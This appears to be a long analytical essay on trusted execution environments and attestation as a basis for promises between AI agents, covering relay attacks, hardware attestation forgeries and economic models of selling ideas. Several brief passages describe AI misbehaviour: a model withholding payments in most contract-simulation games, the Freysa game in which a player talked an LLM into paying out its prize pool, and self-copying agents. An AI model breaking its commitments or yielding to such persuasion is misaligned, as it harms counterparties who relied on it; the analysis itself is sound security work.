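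Protecting only the main processor is not enough for a large language model, which runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs. The GPU starts in a protected state, and the system encrypts traffic between the GPU and the main processor, and between GPUs. The verifier then checks two attestations, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU.

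The machine usually loads the model's weights from a file after starting, so the launch measurement doesn't include them. The measured program can hash the weights and the model's instructions as it loads them, list both hashes in a document, and put the document's hash in the 64 bytes it supplies. The firm can then check which model is running and with what instructions.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the protection slows computation by running the same work on the same B200 GPUs with it on and off. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing.

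| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| The same on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Running models with poorly suited software or settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPUs compute as fast as before, but encrypted communication adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to them. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, the protection made a step 2.4 times as long when the main processor sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one batch.

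Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on a single older GPU. Output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral-7B, or 15%, and from 994 to 820 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, or 17%. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer. They didn't trace the cause, so software settings may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Even the larger slowdown would hardly matter to an agent negotiating an $800 order.

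### Letting a smart contract check the attestation

A language model that judges whether the lunches were good enough can't run on a blockchain, but it can run in a TEE and sign its verdict there. The program running the model creates the key to a blockchain account inside the TEE and includes the account's address in its attestation. A smart contract checks the attestation and registers the address if the measurement matches one on a list of approved programs. The lunch escrow can then release the $800 when a registered account signs the verdict. As long as the key stays inside the TEE, only an approved program can sign a verdict that releases the money.

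*Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (Cristiano, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep a company that orders a network's transactions from trading ahead of its users. The ordering program runs in an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE), and smart contracts check its attestations against a policy stored on the blockchain. On a test network, the system handled 7 to 8 transactions per second, down from 20 to 25 without the protection.

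Checking certificates and signatures on a blockchain is expensive because every node repeats the work. To avoid most of that work, someone can check the attestation off-chain and produce a zero-knowledge proof that they did so correctly. The contract then checks only the proof. Espresso Systems' *zk attestation verification* reports that this reduced the gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work, needed to verify an attestation from Amazon's TEE from 63 million to about 260,000. At a gas price that made the smaller check cost ten cents, the full one would cost about $24.

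A contract can also save money by storing attestation keys it has already verified. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes one that does a quicker check when a report relies on such a key. However, the contract may keep accepting a stored key after the reasons for trusting it no longer hold. If Intel announces a flaw in some firmware, somebody has to update the certificates and version data on the blockchain and make the contract recheck the addresses it registered earlier. Flashbots has designed a system called Flashtestations that also logs changes to this data.

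Whoever controls the list of approved programs has even more power. They could approve a judge that always rules for the caterer, and its attestations would still be valid. A contract also can't recognise a forged attestation if the signature is valid, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that researchers got a blockchain verifier on a test network to accept one.

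### What a valid attestation leaves open

A hash of a model's weights identifies the model but doesn't show how it will behave. GPT-5.6 Sol withheld payments in most of its ContractSim games, and there is no reason to think an attested copy would have paid. If the firm has tested a model, attestation can show that the caterer runs the same one, but the model may still behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Ordinary code that blocks everything except meal counts is easier to assess than a model instructed to keep the list private.

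The program may also contain bugs that let an attacker break in after launch. The launch measurement would stay the same, because it describes only how the machine started. An attacker who breaks in before the machine requests its attestation can have it attest to a key that the attacker holds.

Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the program's inputs are true. The operator controls the disks, network and other devices that feed the machine, and the program usually has no way to check their data directly. Encryption can protect data in transit, but the program still can't tell whether the data was true when it was sent, which is known as the oracle problem.

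Rollback is a less obvious problem. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent has a $1,000 budget and records its spending on an encrypted disk. After it spends $800, the operator restores yesterday's copy of the disk and restarts the machine. The code has not changed, so a new attestation is valid, but the agent's records now show the full $1,000 as unspent. The firm can prevent overspending by keeping the budget in a smart contract, which would reject a second $800 payment regardless of the agent's records.

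Memory can also go out of date. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that makes a server's memory discard new data. The processor then reads the old data as current, because the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP doesn't show how recent the data is.

The operator can also turn the machine off. An attested agent that is supposed to object to a false delivery claim within 24 hours can't do so if the operator cuts its connection for a day.

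### Whether messages reach the attested machine

Even if the caterer's machine is sound, the firm's agent might be talking to a different one. Agents usually connect through TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. The server normally presents a certificate for its name, but some protocols that add attestation to TLS, including Intel's RA-TLS, send the attestation instead. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, note that the client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the connection to another machine running the same software in a TEE.

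The other copy could be acting for a different principal, so a payment might go to the wrong party. The danger is greater if the attacker has broken the TEE on the machine running that copy. Sardar and colleagues note that one compromised TEE anywhere could undermine every connection that relies on this kind of check.

One remedy is to check who owns the machine. Flashbots can now check whether an Intel machine belongs to Google by looking up its identifier in a public Google registry. That helps against an attacker with a compromised server at home, but it doesn't distinguish the caterer's virtual machine from another Google customer's. The firm's agent could also demand an ordinary certificate, but *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) warns that a valid certificate and a valid attestation may come from two different machines.

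In a relay attack, the attacker sits between the firm and the genuine machine. The attacker passes the firm's challenge to the machine, gets a genuine attestation back and forwards it to the firm. If the attestation contains only the firm's challenge, the firm's agent accepts it and sends the attacker the staff list over an encrypted connection.

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed seven ways of binding an attestation to a TLS connection during the handshake, when the two sides agree on keys. Four methods put a single item in the attestation: the client's TLS random number, a separate random challenge, the server's public key, or a value derived from the first message. The other three combine these items. They used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to show that none of the seven methods prevents relay.

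The lunch example used one of the seven, a challenge plus a public key. A relay attack on it works only if the attacker has the private key. CVE-2026-33697, a public vulnerability record with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, concerns this case. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, the vulnerability affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system.

The attack requires a stolen key, which makes it considerably harder than the result alone suggests, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls designs that include the server's certificate robust. But a key can leak without anyone touching the hardware. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) mentions defective software and faulty random number generators that produce predictable keys.

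All seven methods create the attestation too early, before the two sides have the final key that will encrypt their data. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting just after the handshake and including a value derived from a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the firm and the caterer's agent, each with a different secret, so a forwarded attestation would contain the wrong value.

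Privasys, one of the affected developers, switched two of its programs to this approach in September 2026. At that time, Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's AI system and Contrast, an Edgeless Systems product, as vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), the flaw affects only Contrast versions before 1.16.0.

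## What agents can promise from inside a trusted execution environment

Once the caterer's agent can check which program the firm runs, and that its messages reach that program, the program can serve as a promise. A smart contract works this way for money, but anyone can read what it stores, and it can't run a language model. A program in a TEE can use secret information and an AI model to decide, and outsiders can still check the program's code.

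### Following a published rule

A smart contract could not enforce the promise that the firm's agent would choose caterers on merit, because nobody can see an agent's reasons. Attestation helps with this. For example, the firm could publish a program that collects sealed offers and picks the cheapest one from a caterer with a hygiene certificate. Each caterer's agent reads the program and compares its hash with the attested measurement. If they match, the agent knows that a secret commission can't affect the program's choice and that the program won't show the caterer's offer to a rival.

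To make the choice binding, the program also has to control the money. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a wallet contract that can require an attestation with each payment, so a modified copy of the agent can't spend anything. A looser arrangement leaves the agent outside the TEE and puts only its signing key inside. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes signing services that work this way and sign a payment only if it is below a cap, goes to an approved recipient and doesn't exceed a rate limit. Owners can update these rules quickly, which is convenient for them, but a caterer who relies on the rules needs to know who can change them.

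A published rule is also only as reliable as the system that applies it. In November 2024, players of a game called Freysa paid to send messages to a language model, trying to persuade it to hand over the prize pool it controlled. The code and the model's instructions were public. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that one player won about $45,000 after 195 players had sent 482 messages. Attestation would have proved that the published instructions were in force, but it would not have prevented the payout.

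### Selling an idea without giving it away

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to show it to the buyer, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's paradox. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only if the inventor can detect the theft, prove it and afford to sue. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting two AI agents negotiate inside a TEE that releases the idea only if the buyer pays.

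In their model, an idea is worth ω to a buyer who can invest in it, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and only the inventor knows it. An inventor who develops the idea alone gets a fraction α₀ of that value. The inventor can also show just a part of the idea, worth ω̂.

| Outcome | Inventor gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| The inventor shows nothing | α₀ω | 0 |
| The buyer pays P for what it saw | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
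| The buyer uses what it saw without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

Once the buyer has seen something, it always saves the price P by not paying. The inventor expects this and shows nothing. If the idea is worth ω = 0.8 and the inventor can realize a fraction α₀ = 0.4 of that alone, the inventor makes 0.32 and the other 0.48 is lost.

With a TEE, the sale goes as follows:

1. The inventor and the buyer each decide whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, the inventor shows nothing.
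2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the idea.
3. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent.
4. The buyer's agent offers a price within its budget or ends the talks. The inventor's agent checks the offer and accepts or leaves.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor together. Otherwise it deletes everything.

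To predict the price, the paper uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of what the two sides gain compared with having no deal. Here this means splitting the gain of 0.48 equally. The inventor gets 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.56, and the buyer gets 0.24. In general, the inventor's share of the value is

θ = (1 + α₀)/2,

and the price is θω. In the example θ is 0.7, which gives the same price of 0.56.

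The buyer might try for more by giving its agent a budget of only 0.35, just above the 0.32 that the inventor could make alone. This is the same tactic as committing first when dividing ten coins. Stephenson and colleagues note that the inventor's agent can respond by selling only part of the idea. At a 70% share, 0.35 pays for a part worth 0.5. The inventor keeps the rest, worth 0.12 without a buyer, and ends up with 0.47. The buyer gets 0.15, less than it would have made with a generous budget. The inventor can't respond this way if the idea is indivisible, such as a single chemical formula.

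A zero-knowledge proof could show, without a TEE, that an idea has certain properties, but only those the buyer thought to ask about. In the paper's example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses little gasoline, but the product is an elephant.

### How valuable a secret the TEE can protect

The companies that operate TEEs might break into their own machines to steal a valuable idea. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that any k of them could reconstruct it but fewer than k would learn nothing.

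Suppose k providers collude and share the value equally. Each break-in has an independent chance p of coming to light, and if any of them does, every colluder loses C in fines and lost business. The group escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so stealing doesn't pay if

(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C.

The left side is each provider's expected gain and the right side its expected loss, as with a deposit. Rearranging gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

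ω ≤ k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)C/(1 − p)ᵏ.

If k is 3, p is 0.2 and C is $10 million, the group escapes detection 51.2% of the time, and the limit is 3 × 0.488 × 10/0.512, or about $28.6 million. With a single provider it would be $2.5 million. (The paper's main text prints an intermediate step with pᵏ as the chance of detection, which doesn't lead to this formula. The calculation in its appendix does.)

An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit can still sell a part of it that falls below the limit.

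For real cloud companies, the paper estimates a limit of about $1 billion. It assumes five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret, and a 0.5% chance of discovering each break-in. The penalty for each colluding provider is $7.5 billion, one fifth of the estimated value of the future market for such services. The paper assumes that conspiracies are easier to spot than separate break-ins, which raises the chance of catching three colluders from 1.5% to 4.4%. Without that assumption, the limit falls to about $340 million.

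Either figure has to cover everything the providers could steal at once, just as a shared deposit has to cover every promise an agent could break at once. The calculation also leaves out attackers who have no cloud business to lose.

### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that tries to pay θω but misses by a random amount, up to E in either direction. The inventor's agent refuses an offer that is too low, and the buyer's budget caps one that is too high. They set the budget at θ, the price of the most valuable idea possible.

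At θ = 0.6, the buyer still profits on average as long as E is below 0.6, compared with 0.4 if the agent has no budget limit. The limit helps less when the inventor's share is larger. At the 0.7 from the example, the same calculation gives about 0.36 with the limit and 0.30 without it. For very large errors, where E is 2θ, the paper derives an average payoff for the buyer of

(6 − 11θ)/24.

This is positive only if θ is below 6/11, or about 0.55. At θ = 0.7 it is −0.07, so the buyer would do better to stay out.

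The paper overstates these safeguards when it describes them as preserving most of the gains from trade. The buyer's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much, and the inventor's agent rejects every low offer, so half of all deals fall through however small the errors are. The buyer could tell its agent to aim slightly high, but the paper finds that with very large errors this benefits the buyer only if θ is below a half. Under equal bargaining, θ is above a half whenever the idea has any value to the inventor alone.

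Mistakes by the inventor's agent do less harm in the model, because the agent can only err by showing too little. The sale then brings in less money, but the inventor loses nothing by trying.

However, the model assumes that errors are accidental and that the buyer's agent sees the idea's true value. In practice, the inventor's agent would have a reason to exaggerate, and language models are fairly easy to mislead. A TEE protects an idea regardless of its value, so it would not stop the inventor's agent from overselling a worthless one.

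### Forgetting as a commitment

If there is no deal, the buyer's agent has to forget the idea. People can't forget on demand, and game theory usually assumes perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they knew or did. A player's information set is a group of situations that the player can't tell apart when choosing a move. With perfect recall, players can still tell apart any situations they could distinguish earlier.

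*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) drops this assumption by adding an imaginary pill to the game. Taking it merges some of a player's information sets, so the player can no longer distinguish situations it could otherwise tell apart. The pill works once, erases information permanently, and has no direct effect on payoffs. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see this happen, so they can rely on it.

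In one version of Arrow's information paradox, a spy sells a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays through an intermediary and then inspects the list. If it doesn't want the list, it gets its money back only after taking a pill that erases its memory of the names. The KGB can also make the spy take the pill, so that nobody else can buy the same names.

Forgetting can also help a seller set prices. Suppose a customer visits a shop on two days and would pay the same amount each day, anywhere from $0 to $1 with equal likelihood. A shop that remembers the customer will charge more on the second day to someone who bought on the first. Customers anticipate this, so some of them hold back. In equilibrium, the shop charges 30 cents on the first day, and only customers who value the product at 60 cents or more buy it. On the second day they pay 60 cents, and everyone else can buy for 30. The shop's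 average revenue is

0.4 × (0.30 + 0.60) + 0.3 × 0.30 = $0.45.

If the shop visibly forgets the customer overnight, it charges 50 cents both days and half of customers buy each time, which brings in an average of 50 cents per customer over the two days. Schlegel and Sun present this as an advantage for the shop, and it is, but the customer's average gain falls from 32.5 cents to 25, and the combined gain of shop and customer falls slightly.

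Forgetting can also strengthen a bargainer's position. In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a rug and the seller asks for $10,000. Each suspects that the other might be too stubborn to give in, so both hold out and waste time. If the buyer takes a pill that stops it from knowing how long it has waited, the seller can't wear it down and accepts $4,000. Only the buyer takes the pill in the paper's example. If both took it, both might hold out.

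The same approach can remove the incentive to build a reputation for violence. A gang kills shopkeepers who pay too little partly to frighten the next shopkeeper. If all the shopkeepers visibly forget the past together, the gang gains nothing from further killings and accepts small payments.

A program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can come close to guaranteeing that it will forget a secret. It receives the secret in encrypted memory, outputs only its decision and then erases the rest, and outsiders can check in advance that the code does this. If the program saves the secret to disk, though, the operator may be able to undo the erasure by restoring an old copy.

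### Whether language models act on the evidence

An agent can bargain openly inside a TEE only if it is willing to disclose its secrets there. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (March 2026), Bottazzi and Park tested this willingness in ten models. Each model represented an inventor, and a buyer's agent asked it for full technical details. Each model did five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs across all models. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

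In the first condition, the instructions told the model that it was not in a TEE. In the second, they told it that it was. In the other two, the model also had to call a tool that checked the attestation, and the check either passed or failed.

| Model | Told "no TEE" | Told "TEE" | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
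| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| **All models** | **0.303** | **0.445** | **0.468** | **0.091** |

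Every model disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check barely changed average disclosure, though it rose in seven models and fell in three. The largest falls were in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the older models. Without those two, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Both disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs after a passed check. They may have had trouble combining a tool call with a full answer, rather than distrusting the result.

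Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because there was no real TEE for the models to verify. The tool only returned text reporting that the check had passed. A dishonest operator could give an agent the same text, so Claude Opus 4.6's caution might be sensible.

It would be safer for the inventor to check the attestation from outside before handing over the idea, and then instruct the agent to disclose everything. The prompt in the experiment instead told the agents to balance progress on the deal against the risk of a leak.

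In an earlier experiment, Bottazzi and Park had models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, with and without private negotiations of this kind. With private negotiations, the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although Bottazzi and Park had expected more alliances.

### Keys that no person can use

A program in a TEE can also create a key and never reveal it, so that even the program's developers can't sign with it. In October 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and a team from Flashbots demonstrated this with TEE_HEE, an agent with its own Ethereum wallet and X account. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how they did it.

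Giving the program sole control of the wallet was easy, because it generated the private key inside an Intel TDX machine and had no code to send it out. The X account was harder, because the developers already knew its password. They gave the program that password and the password to an email account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options and changed its password to one that only the program knew. It then did the same on X, linked the account to that email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. Only then did it request an attestation, which included the X account's name, so anyone who had checked the code could tell that the takeover was complete.

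The agent then posted every 30 minutes. But its language model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, and the attestation did not show that OpenRouter returned the model's real output. *truth of AI Agent*, by Phala, the company whose software ran the agent, adds that outsiders could not yet rebuild the operating system exactly from its source code.

The developers could also switch off the machine at any time, and after seven days the program would reveal the account's credentials to them. A later project, *TEE.CEO*, described one of its programs as running alongside TEE_HEE, so the agent seems to have run for more than a week, but by then its developers could have regained the account.

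Within hours of the launch, somebody created a cryptocurrency called $TEE. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that the token's total value approached $50 million within six hours and had fallen to about $20 million by the next day. A statement on the agent's profile denied any connection, and Phala argued that the attestation data made this easy to verify. The attestation could show that the agent's program had no code to create a token, but not whether a developer had bought some using a private wallet.

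*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that an operator can still shut down an agent that has a wallet. If the only copy of the key is inside the machine, a shutdown can also make the wallet's money inaccessible to everyone.

### One attested copy and everything else the principal does

Attestation covers only one running program, and the program's principal can still run others. Suppose the firm's agent shows the caterer an attested program that can't pay more than $650 for the lunches. If this were the firm's only way to buy lunch, the caterer would do best to accept, since cooking costs $600. But if the caterer refuses, the firm can start a second program with a limit of $800. The caterer's agent knows this, so it has little reason to accept the first program's limit.

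Promises to forget have the same weakness, because a TEE can enforce them only for data that never existed outside it. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that software agents could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it. A TEE can stop a buyer from keeping an idea that the buyer saw only during the negotiation, but it can't make the inventor forget, so an inventor who promises to sell the idea only once can still offer it to someone else. A deposit also doesn't automatically cover copies of the agent that made it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that copy themselves onto new servers, in one version with a separate wallet for each copy. A deposit from one copy would then put none of the others' money at risk.

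Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tries to tie an agent's identity to its computation. He generated the 416 weights of a tiny neural network from a private key, and a program on a test blockchain rejected any step without a proof that the weights matched. This stops a different network from taking over the agent's recorded history. But anyone with the key can generate the same network and run it elsewhere, and the operator can still halt the agent.

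It is more effective to restrict the thing the promise is about, such as the firm's money. If the firm's entire lunch budget sits in a wallet that only the $650 program can use, a second program has nothing to spend until the firm finds more money. A promise about everything a principal does requires someone to hold the principal responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes tracing each signed action back through a chain of keys to a human principal, so nobody has to decide whether two copies are the same agent. The firm could then put down a deposit that it forfeits if any of its agents pays more than $650 for Friday's lunches. But the chain covers only actions signed with keys linked to the firm, so an employee could still phone another caterer and pay $800 in cash.

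## Trust in chip makers and data centre operators

Every promise an agent makes from inside a TEE depends on the attestation being genuine. If the caterer could forge one, it could show the firm the hash of a program that passes only meal counts to the kitchen, while running one that copies the staff list. Since September 2025, researchers have demonstrated several ways to forge attestations, some of which need no special equipment.

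### Whom the firm has to trust

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as a way to separate three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. When the firm sends its staff list to the caterer's machine, the firm has to trust whoever runs and secures the chip. The manufacturer, usually Intel or AMD, designs the chip, writes the firmware that enforces isolation and certifies the keys that sign attestations. The operator, which might be a cloud company or the caterer itself, controls the hypervisor and the network and can open the server's case. Governments can order either to cooperate, sometimes in secret.

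*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer whose employer builds a network on TEEs, distinguishes custody from the isolation and measurement that chip makers supply. Custody concerns who physically holds the machine and whether they guard it against tampering. A standard Intel or AMD attestation contains no information about either.

Attestation can't show where a chip is, because the chip has no way to detect its location. Its certificate shows that Intel or AMD made it, and would be the same in a guarded data centre or a garage. Google, for example, publishes the firmware that its confidential virtual machines use. Anyone with a suitable Intel server can run that firmware at home, and the attestation will look the same as one from Google's data centre, because Google adds no signature of its own.

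Cloud customers can often ignore this gap because they know which company they are renting from. But *Proof of Cloud* points out that the people who use a cloud customer's service don't know this. The firm knows only what the caterer tells it about the machine.

### Attacks since September 2025

The table lists six recent attacks. SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory, and the BIOS is the firmware that starts a server. "Out of scope" means the vendor doesn't claim to protect against that kind of attack.

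| Attack | Platform | What the attacker needs | What the researchers did | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access and about $1,000 of equipment | Extracted an attestation key and forged attestations | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Forged Intel attestations and read a signing key inside an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |
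| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan chips | Control of the server's software and firmware | Extracted the secret behind a chip's attestation keys | No action necessary |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Brief physical access, control of the software and $159 in parts | Forged attestations and read protected memory on Intel TDX | Both vendors generally treat physical attacks as out of scope |
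| Mior (autumn 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on a Zen 5 chip | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed memory, and forged attestations | Firmware dated August, with a further update planned for December |
| Skyfall (autumn 2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Read processor state and a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August, with a further update planned for November |

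WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how server TEEs encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so someone watching the traffic between processor and memory can recognise repeated values. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that this design lets a server protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes under Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Previous research had estimated that suitable equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. Intel told them that an update can't fix the encryption, so the affected chips will remain vulnerable.

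DDRop uses the cheap device that makes memory discard new data. De Meulemeester and colleagues used it to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate program, and the TDX system accepted that measurement as real. The attack works even in Intel's stricter memory mode, although that mode does protect other customers' virtual machines. The parts cost $159 per device if somebody builds ten, excluding labour and research. The researchers have published their designs, so anyone copying them would save most of the research cost.

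BadFuse needs no physical access. In Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, the target is AMD's protection against machines that run old firmware with known flaws. Each chip has a secret root seed, s₂₅₅, from which it computes a chain of values:

sᵢ₋₁ = hash(sᵢ).

The attestation key for firmware version v depends on sᵥ. Old firmware can hash its sᵥ to get the keys of older versions, but it can't reverse the hash to get the key of a newer one. (The real chip repeats this for several layers of firmware.) Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan, AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. With it they could sign attestations for any version, including those AMD hasn't released.

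AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because an attacker must first exploit another flaw, which AMD had already disclosed. This defence is weak because the earlier flaw is in code that nobody can change after manufacture, and an attacker can always reinstall the old firmware to reach it. AMD's earlier fix relied on old firmware being unable to produce newer keys, but BadFuse lets it do so. The firm can protect itself by rejecting attestations from Milan chips, since Shen and Qin found that later generations don't have the earlier flaw.

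The Mior attack interferes with AMD's security processor while the server starts. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it succeeded in reading and changing memory in all 1,000 attempts, though on only one chip. The same group at ETH Zurich had already attacked SEV-SNP's start-up in *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) and again in *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026). AMD can patch each flaw, but it has not yet made start-up reliable.

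### Why a forged attestation is worse for promises than for privacy

An attack that only reads memory exposes the data on the machine under attack, but an extracted attestation key does wider damage. With such a key, Chuang and colleagues could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they forged one with nonsensical measurements and that Intel's verification software still gave it the highest trust rating.

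Forged attestations also threaten privacy, because people may send secrets to a fake TEE. A firm can limit that damage by sending only data whose exposure would do little harm. But when the firm relies on the caterer's promise, the attestation is its only reason to believe that the caterer is running the agreed program. If an attestation can be forged for any program, it gives the firm no additional evidence. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only if somebody discovers the theft.

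A TEE also faces a more dangerous attacker when it enforces a promise than when it keeps data private. A company that wants privacy usually worries about its cloud provider, which has a reputation to protect. In the lunch deal, the caterer makes the promise, profits from breaking it and may own the machine. It can buy a server and extract the key before it has any customers.

If the caterer can sell each staff list for $500, two sales would cover the $1,000 cost of the TEE.fail equipment, and one would cover the parts for DDRop. This leaves out labour and the server, but one key would work against all 20 of the caterer's customers, bringing the gain to $10,000. A deposit would help less than usual, because a valid-looking attestation makes the caterer a less obvious suspect when a list leaks.

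Even an attack that only reads memory can sometimes let someone break a promise. The firm recognises the caterer's program by a public key in the program's attestation. If the caterer copies the matching private key out of the TEE, it can sign messages as the program, even though the original attestation is still genuine.

### What happened to networks that relied on attestation

Some blockchain networks let strangers run their machines because attestation seemed to remove the need to trust the owners. The WireTap researchers tested their attack against four such networks, Phala, Secret, Crust and IntegriTEE. They joined Secret's test network with a forged attestation and received a secret that its nodes share. According to SecurityWeek, they also obtained keys from Phala and Secret that let them decrypt smart contract data across each network.

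Chuang and colleagues then attacked BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to build Ethereum blocks and handles millions of dollars a month. On a copy that was not in production, they showed that a dishonest operator could read users' transactions and trade ahead of them without detection. They also attacked dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TDX. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so a language model appeared to be running on protected hardware when it had no protection. An agent that hires an AI judge could be deceived in the same way.

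Smart contracts that check attestations have a similar weakness. Automata's verifier accepted a forged attestation on a test network, and Automata has deployed its verification software on 11 main networks. A contract is exposed to forged attestations if it admits any machine that passes this check, though some projects also use a list of approved machines or require a deposit.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that responded publicly either already restricted who could run a machine or introduced restrictions afterwards. Secret, for instance, admits machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically, while other machines need a place on an approved list or a vote. None of the networks said it would keep accepting a valid attestation as the only requirement.

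### The case for the vendors

Intel and AMD never promised to stop these physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix for the same reason. Both companies designed their server TEEs for data centres, where the operator is supposed to provide physical security. The networks that used these TEEs to avoid trusting operators relied on a protection the vendors had excluded.

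A guarded data centre makes physical attacks much harder. Google protects its sites with armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, so a stranger can't walk in and attach a device to a server. Insiders are a more realistic threat. Researchers who built an earlier device of this kind told SecurityWeek that rogue employees, technicians and police could carry out such attacks, and that someone could tamper with the memory before delivery.

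Vendors can also fix many software flaws. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD addressed more than 200 vulnerabilities in one month, including critical flaws in TDX software, though some fixes were not yet available. Because an attestation includes the firmware version, the firm can refuse to deal with a machine until its operator installs the fix. This works against most software flaws, but not on Milan chips, where an attacker with the root seed can forge the version too.

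Attacks such as Mior and BadFuse also require control of the server, which ordinary cloud customers don't have. Somebody who rents an unprotected virtual machine already trusts the operator not to look inside, so switching to a flawed TEE leaves them no worse off. The TEE can still stop a curious employee at the operator who isn't prepared to modify the server.

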